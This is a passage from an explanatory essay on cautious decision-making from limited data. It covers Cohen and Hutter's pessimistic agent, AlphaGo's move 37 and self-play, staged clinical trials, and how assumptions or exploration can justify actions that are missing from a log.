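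Cohen and Hutter prove that the cautious agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent does better than the mentor by learning to pick heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that a highly pessimistic agent could outperform people in more complex settings by exploiting patterns that people overlook, if the evidence for those patterns is strong.

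The agent in these results could not be built for a complex environment, because its calculations are intractable. The results also assume that the true world is among the agent's models, and the performance guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite time. A related theorem implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. This rules out beneficial new treatments as well as disastrous ones, because the theorem applies to good and bad events alike. The agent can use a new treatment only after the mentor has tried it.

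The optimizer's curse is another reason for caution. If a learner picks D from thousands of untried actions, D's high estimate is only weak evidence that it is good. This concern applies much less when only one action is shortlisted and trying it takes few resources, because the trial would expose any error in the estimate.

### Move 37

In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, its 37th move surprised professional commentators, some of whom first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo's developers later reported that its model of human play gave the move a probability of about one in 10,000.

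A learner restricted to records of human games would have had little reason to play the move. A log of 10,000 comparable positions would have included about one example of such a move. Hoeffding's margin for one record is 1.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the lower bound on the move's chance of winning would have been zero. A penalty for unlikely actions would also have counted against the move, however good it was.

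AlphaGo could generate new data about moves that were rare or missing in human play, because the rules of Go are known exactly and a computer can play out any legal move and determine who wins. It first learned to predict moves from human games, then played against itself many times and used the results to learn which positions lead to a win. During the match, it also searched through possible continuations before choosing a move.

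The same evidence could also lead a pessimistic agent to choose an unusual move. With 10,000 simulated games from a position, Hoeffding's margin falls to about 0.014, so an agent using the lower-confidence-bound rule could choose the move if it wins often. The agent would reject the move based on the human log but might accept it after self-play, while remaining just as cautious. An agent that treats the rules of the game as known also has no reason to consider a world in which this one move eliminates all later rewards.

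Even in Go, self-play measures how well a move does against the program, not against a particular human. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo, according to its developers, had also considered about a one-in-10,000 choice for a human. AlphaGo misjudged the position that followed and lost. AlphaGo won the second game, but move 37 may not have been the reason. Still, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger than AlphaGo without learning from any human games. This is good evidence that human records do not limit how strong a program can become when it can generate reliable data of its own.

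### Evidence that can admit a new strategy

A game-playing program can test a strategy in thousands of games against itself. A hospital can't do that with D, but it can run a staged trial, in which each stage goes ahead only if the earlier results are good enough. Suppose doctors use D ten times and stop if it succeeds three times or fewer. Otherwise, they use it 90 more times. Under the uniform prior, the trial stops early 36% of the time. When it continues, D's expected success rate is 0.67, slightly better than B's. On average, the successes gained over B in the 90 further uses outnumber those lost in the first ten.

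Stopping early loses little information. Even after three successes in ten, D has less than a 2% chance of being better than B. Staging does much less to limit harms that are slow to appear. If D causes a disease ten years later, the first ten patients will look fine when the doctors decide whether to continue.

Organisations that make many low-risk decisions can collect such evidence continuously. Jiang and Xie mention that companies using contextual bandits often add a little random exploration so that the log supports more policies. Giving D to 1% of 10,000 users would produce about 100 records, each with a known logging probability. An analyst could then evaluate "always D" by reweighting.

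A policy can learn from trying a new action only if it still sometimes takes that action. Ni and colleagues warn in a position paper that training can make a rare but good action so improbable that the policy seldom tries it during later learning. They cite evidence that reinforcement learning on pretrained language models often mainly changes how frequently the models produce behaviours they already had. Someone who expects to continue training a policy after deployment therefore has a reason to leave some unfamiliar actions available at deployment.

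Simulators can replace live trials when people understand the relevant mechanisms well. The rules of Go are exact, and the physics of a robot arm is usually known well enough to be useful. Jiang and Xie point out that accurate simulators of patients, students or customers are much harder to build, because they must reproduce human biology and psychology. A simulator fitted only to the old log can produce a million simulated uses of D, but they all depend on the same assumption about how D resembles the logged actions. Laboratory measurements or records from another hospital would add new evidence.

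An analyst can also state an assumption that lets evidence about logged actions inform estimates for actions the data do not contain. A hypothetical hospital has records of three groups of patients, with 4,000 records for each group. One group received only a drug, another received only therapy, and the third received neither.

| Treatment | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Drug only | 0.60 |
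| Therapy only | 0.58 |
| Both | no records |

If the benefits add up, the combination should succeed $0.60+0.58-0.50=0.68$ of the time. This estimate has a standard error of about 0.014, so its lower bound at two standard errors is 0.65. That is above the estimate for the drug alone, so the lower-confidence-bound rule would choose the combination even though nobody has tried it.

No patient in the log received both treatments, so we can't use it to test whether their benefits add together. But we can use it to estimate how wrong that assumption would have to be to reverse the choice. According to the estimates, the combination is better than the drug alone unless an interaction between the treatments lowers the combination's success rate by more than eight percentage points. A pharmacologist may be able to judge whether such an interaction is plausible, which is much easier than predicting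 how well an entirely unknown treatment would work.

Assumptions need more care when decisions come in sequence. In ordinary prediction, an analyst can often learn a function well if her model is flexible enough to represent it. Jiang and Xie explain that this flexibility is often not enough in reinforcement learning, where the learner fits each new estimate to targets computed from earlier ones. The model may also need to represent those intermediate targets, most of which are not the true values of any policy. An expert can judge whether two treatments are likely to interact, but judging whether a neural network can represent every target that arises during training is much harder. For a long treatment plan, a short trial of the one untried step may be easier to defend than an assumption about the whole plan.
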